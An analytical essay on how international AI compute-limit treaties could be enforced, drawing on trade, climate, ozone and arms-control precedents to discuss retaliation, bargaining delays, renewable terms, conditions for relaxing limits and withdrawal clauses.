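Under some proposals, each party would hold a key to the others' AI hardware and could stop their training by withholding it. The threat is believable because a party loses almost nothing by withholding a key. For the same reason, few governments would give a key to a rival, which might withhold it in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

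Courts can act whether or not foreign governments are willing to, but they need a law to apply. The White House accord isn't a law, and Chinese courts, which the Communist Party controls, would be very unlikely to rule against their own government.

### Proportionate retaliation

Parties that can't compare their benefits from an agreement also can't compare the harm they suffer from violations. Suppose one country trains a model with three times the permitted compute, and another responds by withholding 50,000 chips. The first country will call this excessive, the second will call it lenient, and they will have no common unit for judging who is right.

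The World Trade Organization handles this problem by measuring the harm from a breach in lost trade. When a member loses a dispute and doesn't change its policy, the winner may ask to impose tariffs in return. If the two disagree about the amount, arbitrators limit it to the value of the trade that the breach prevents. In 1999 the United States claimed that the European ban on hormone-treated beef cost it $202 million a year in exports. The arbitrators estimated what Americans would have sold without the ban and allowed retaliation against $116.8 million of European goods. They didn't have to decide how much Europeans cared about hormones or how badly American ranchers had suffered.

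Permission to retaliate does little for a party that can't risk retaliating. In 2007, in a dispute over online gambling, arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to suspend $21 million a year of American intellectual property rights, rather than the $3.4 billion it had requested. For years afterwards it suspended none, because a quarrel with the United States could cost it more than the gambling had earned.

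The trade rule also doesn't reliably deter breaches. The European Union, for example, accepted the American tariffs and kept its ban. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that a punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the breach benefited it, however much the breach harmed others. If a breach earns a government $10 million and costs its victim $4 million, retaliation worth $4 million leaves the violator $6 million ahead. If the violator had only an even chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be at least $20 million.

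This stricter standard suits parties that can't compare their benefits, because it weighs the violator's gain against the violator's own loss. The other parties still have to estimate that gain, which the violator has good reason to understate.

An AI agreement could settle much of this in advance by stating penalties in the same units as the limits. The Kyoto Protocol did so for emissions. A country that exceeded its target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 percent. Similarly, an AI developer that exceeded its compute limit by 10 units could lose 20 or 30 units from its next allowance. But Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced its withdrawal from the protocol in 2011 and never made up the excess. A smaller future allowance is a weak penalty if the violator can leave first, and it doesn't take away the model the violator has already trained. The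 agreement should therefore also require inspectors to seal that model.

Enforcement also needs to be fast. The United States began its beef case in 1996 but didn't raise its tariffs until 1999. In Gan's example, the other parties have at most 12 months to respond to a breakout, and less as the pause goes on. An AI agreement could allow a limited response at once, such as halting chip deliveries, and let arbitrators decide within weeks whether it may continue. If the accusation proved false, the accuser would owe the delayed chips and compensation.

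### Management or punishment?

Some scholars doubt that treaties need much punishment. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the best-known of them, argue that governments mostly intend to keep their promises. They trace most breaches to ambiguous treaties, governments' lack of capacity to comply, and social or economic changes that nobody controls. They propose settling disputes over what a treaty means, providing money and expertise, and making each party's conduct visible. On this view, sanctions are costly and are used mainly by strong states against weak ones.

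Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally high, but they attribute it to governments mostly signing treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A good record on these treaties therefore doesn't show that governments would comply with a demanding one without enforcement.

In one model of a trade agreement, the punishment needed to deter cheating grows quickly as the tariff cuts get deeper. The threat of two periods without cooperation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of ending cooperation forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the agreement.

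They also give examples of breaches that ambiguity can't explain. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, built under the naval treaties, was 20 percent heavier than announced. In trade, governments often break rules they fully understand in order to protect a domestic industry that demands it. Leaders may prefer moderate penalties, which discourage constant cheating but leave them free to cheat when domestic pressure is strong enough.

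Rules against oil pollution at sea give some support to both sides. Until 1978 they limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, and tankers discharged between three and thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all owners complied. Inspectors could see the tanks, as the managerial school would recommend. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its owner about $20,000 a day. An AI agreement could copy this by barring companies from insuring, supplying or renting any data centre that lacked a valid inspection certificate.

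*On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that no one can establish the general level of compliance empirically, so counting breaches won't settle how best to secure it. For AI, the best approach probably depends on what was promised. A government that files incident reports late may need clearer definitions or more staff. One that runs a secret training project needs a reason to fear discovery. Perfect compliance with the San Francisco Declaration, which requires almost nothing, would be little evidence that its signatories would keep to a compute limit.

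### Treaties that enforce themselves

In 1994 Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in an environmental treaty if any could leave and the others would respond by acting only in their own interest. Suppose there are ten identical countries, each unit of restraint is worth 1 to every country, and a country gives up *x*²/2 to supply *x* units. Members choose the restraint that is best for them as a group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

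| Members | Restraint by each member | Total restraint | Net gain of a member | Net gain of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

If all ten countries join the agreement, each gains 50. But a country that leaves gains 81.5, because the other nine each reduce their restraint only from 10 units to 9. Reducing it further would hurt the nine as well, so a threat to do so isn't believable. Countries keep leaving until only three remain, and the ten together then get about an eighth of the extra benefit that full cooperation would bring. Barrett found that large treaties hold together mainly when there is little to gain from them.

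If the same example had only two countries, neither would leave, because leaving would end the treaty. This is more encouraging for a compute limit between the United States and China than for one that needs ten capable countries to show restraint.

Every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which seems to contradict Barrett. His first explanation, which Downs and colleagues cite, was that the treaty may have achieved little more than countries would have done without it. He later emphasised its trade measures, under which members stopped buying the controlled chemicals from non-members and later stopped selling to them.

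Suppose the ten countries add such a rule, and trade between any two of them is worth 5 to each. A country that left the full treaty would gain 31.5 from the others' restraint but lose 45 in trade, so it would stay. A country outside would want to join once six others had joined, but not if only five had. Trade measures therefore work well with an entry-into-force condition that requires at least six members.

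Each member also loses 5 by cutting off trade, so members need a reason to do it. Members of the Montreal Protocol had one, because its ban on trade with non-members kept production from moving to countries without limits and protected their own manufacturers from unregulated competitors. An AI agreement could work similarly if members refused to buy AI services from developers outside it. Their own developers, burdened by the limits, would press them to enforce the ban.

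### Longer agreements and harder bargaining

Good enforcement can delay an agreement. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that governments have to choose terms before they can enforce them, and that the prospect of a lasting deal makes it easier to enforce but harder to reach. A party that expects to cooperate for decades has more to lose by cheating and more to gain by holding out for better terms.

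In his model, two governments can choose between two deals, and each waits for the other to give in. Suppose one deal gives the first government 0.7 a year and the second 0.3, and the other deal reverses the shares. Each government loses 0.2 a year while they have no agreement. A cheater gets 1.2 a year until the other side discovers the cheating, and cooperation then ends for good. The discount rate in the table is how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay, either because the government is impatient or the deal may not last.

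| Discount rate | Average time to agree, if nobody gives in at once | Longest time a breach can go undetected without making cheating worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 year | 1.1 years |
| 10% | 4 years | 4.4 years |
| 5% | 8 years | 8.8 years |

Halving the discount rate doubles both figures, so the agreement can survive if inspectors take twice as long, but the parties also take twice as long to reach it. The last column is for the government with the smaller share, which is more tempted to cheat. With equal shares of 0.5 and a discount rate of 10 percent, inspectors could take 6.9 years instead of 4.4, so unequal terms need faster monitoring.

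Fearon finds this kind of waiting in the early Cold War. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued against giving up America's military advantage for little in return, because he thought the Soviet economy couldn't sustain the arms race indefinitely. An American government that expects China to run short of chips, or a Chinese one that expects to catch up, could reason the same way about AI.

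Deadlines help only if the parties believe them. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, governments made their main concessions just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out in 1967. In the Uruguay Round, two rounds later, they let several such deadlines pass.

The model's main limitation is that it allows only two deals. If the governments could compromise between them and knew each other's preferences, they would normally agree at once. If each knows only how much waiting would harm it, long delays can return, because governments hold out to show that they can tolerate waiting. Fearon also concedes that discount rates are hard to measure, so history can only illustrate his argument.

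He adds that governments won't bargain seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. They may sign something vague instead. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November would fit this description, though vague principles can also be the first step towards a real agreement.

### Permanent or renewable?

A shorter term lowers the stakes, so governments agree sooner. In the example above, with a discount rate of 10 percent, the governments take four years on average to agree on permanent terms. By the same reasoning, they would take an average of 1.6 years if the terms held for five years before the next round of bargaining, and about nine months if the terms held for two years.

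The disadvantage is that the contest starts again whenever a term ends. In the model these effects cancel exactly, so neither government expects to gain more in total from a shorter term. But the limits begin sooner, which matters a lot if the next few years are the most dangerous.

The parties also have to decide what happens if they can't agree on a renewal. If the old terms continue, there is no gap in protection, but the government that those terms favour has no reason to renegotiate them. The parties would then be fighting over permanent terms in the first negotiation after all. If the limits lapse, the government that fears a race less has more bargaining power.

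In 2001, Barbara Koremenos gave another reason for short terms, which is that parties often don't know how an agreement will divide the gains. Suppose a government thinks it is equally likely to gain 6 units a year from a deal or lose 10, and that two years' experience will show which. It would refuse a fixed ten-year deal because it would lose 20 units on average. But it would sign a two-year deal that it could renew for another eight years. It would lose 4 units on average in the first two years, then have an even chance of finding the deal good and gaining 48 more by renewing, so the renewable deal is worth 20 units on average.

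Two sides can sign a short agreement and renegotiate it later even if they disagree about whose estimate is right or whose gain is larger. This works best when they learn quickly and renegotiation is easy. Koremenos expects longer terms where renegotiation is difficult, and an AI treaty would be difficult to renegotiate every two years because it would involve inspectors, chip registers and legislatures that need persuading. The parties could keep the inspections permanent and renegotiate only the limits.

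### When to relax the limits

A compute limit prevents benefits as well as dangers, so most parties will want to know when it will end. Finke reviews earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and finds that none specifies an achievement that would end it. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

Finke therefore proposes four criteria for a relaxation condition, which is a stated condition for raising the limit. Accuracy means the condition tracks whether the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to meet it only on paper. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the parties have met it. The condition should also preserve sovereignty, by leaving each country a plausible way out, and have a successful precedent. For governments that take AI risk as seriously as nuclear war, he ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty,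 verifiability and precedent.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One global AI project under common control | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

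People can cheat on each condition for relaxing the limits. Developers can stockpile chips before a fixed date, and opponents of relaxation can stage incidents to keep the limits in place. Progress in safety is the most accurate condition but the hardest to define. Finke describes a safeguard that paid testers attacked for 3,000 hours without finding a single method that defeated it on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people found such methods within five days.

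Finke recommends leaving the definition until later. The agreement would limit compute for five years, during which a new body would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties themselves would have to accept these conditions. If they didn't, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke takes the idea from the Vienna Convention, which left its limits for later. Because AI moves much faster, he would impose the limits at once and postpone only the conditions for lifting them.

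This lets the parties postpone an argument they can't yet settle until they have five years of evidence. But a government could end the limits by rejecting every proposal and refusing an extension. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of the parties approve the conditions. The agreement could also set a default between the two extremes, such as raising the limit by a small fixed factor each year until the parties agree.

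### Leaving

| Treaty | Earliest exit | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | End of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Any time, for extraordinary events | 3 months | North Korea left in 2003, but many members don't recognise its exit |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Any time, for extraordinary events | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
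| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | After 4 years | 1 year | Nobody has left |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | After 3 years | 1 year | The United States left, rejoined and left again |

A right to leave makes governments more willing to join an agreement, but it also lets them escape when the agreement becomes a burden. Even without a withdrawal clause, a country may still leave under the general law of treaties if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and in rare cases after a fundamental change of circumstances.

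Finke would allow withdrawal only for extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has been far behind but acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. Members would need to be free of their limits before it caught up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he would make the notice period no longer than that. Of 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author studied, 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

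His reasoning covers a threat from outside, but a member might also leave in order to race the other members. It could build data centres legally, give notice, and start training four months later. The others would want as much warning as possible, and MIRI's draft sets a notice period of 12 months. The agreement could require four months' notice if inspectors confirm an outside threat and 12 months' notice for any other reason.

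The agreement could also keep a country that leaves liable for penalties it had already incurred, which would have removed one advantage of Canada's exit from Kyoto. Like the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, it could keep a member bound while that member is fighting a war, when it would be most tempted to leave.
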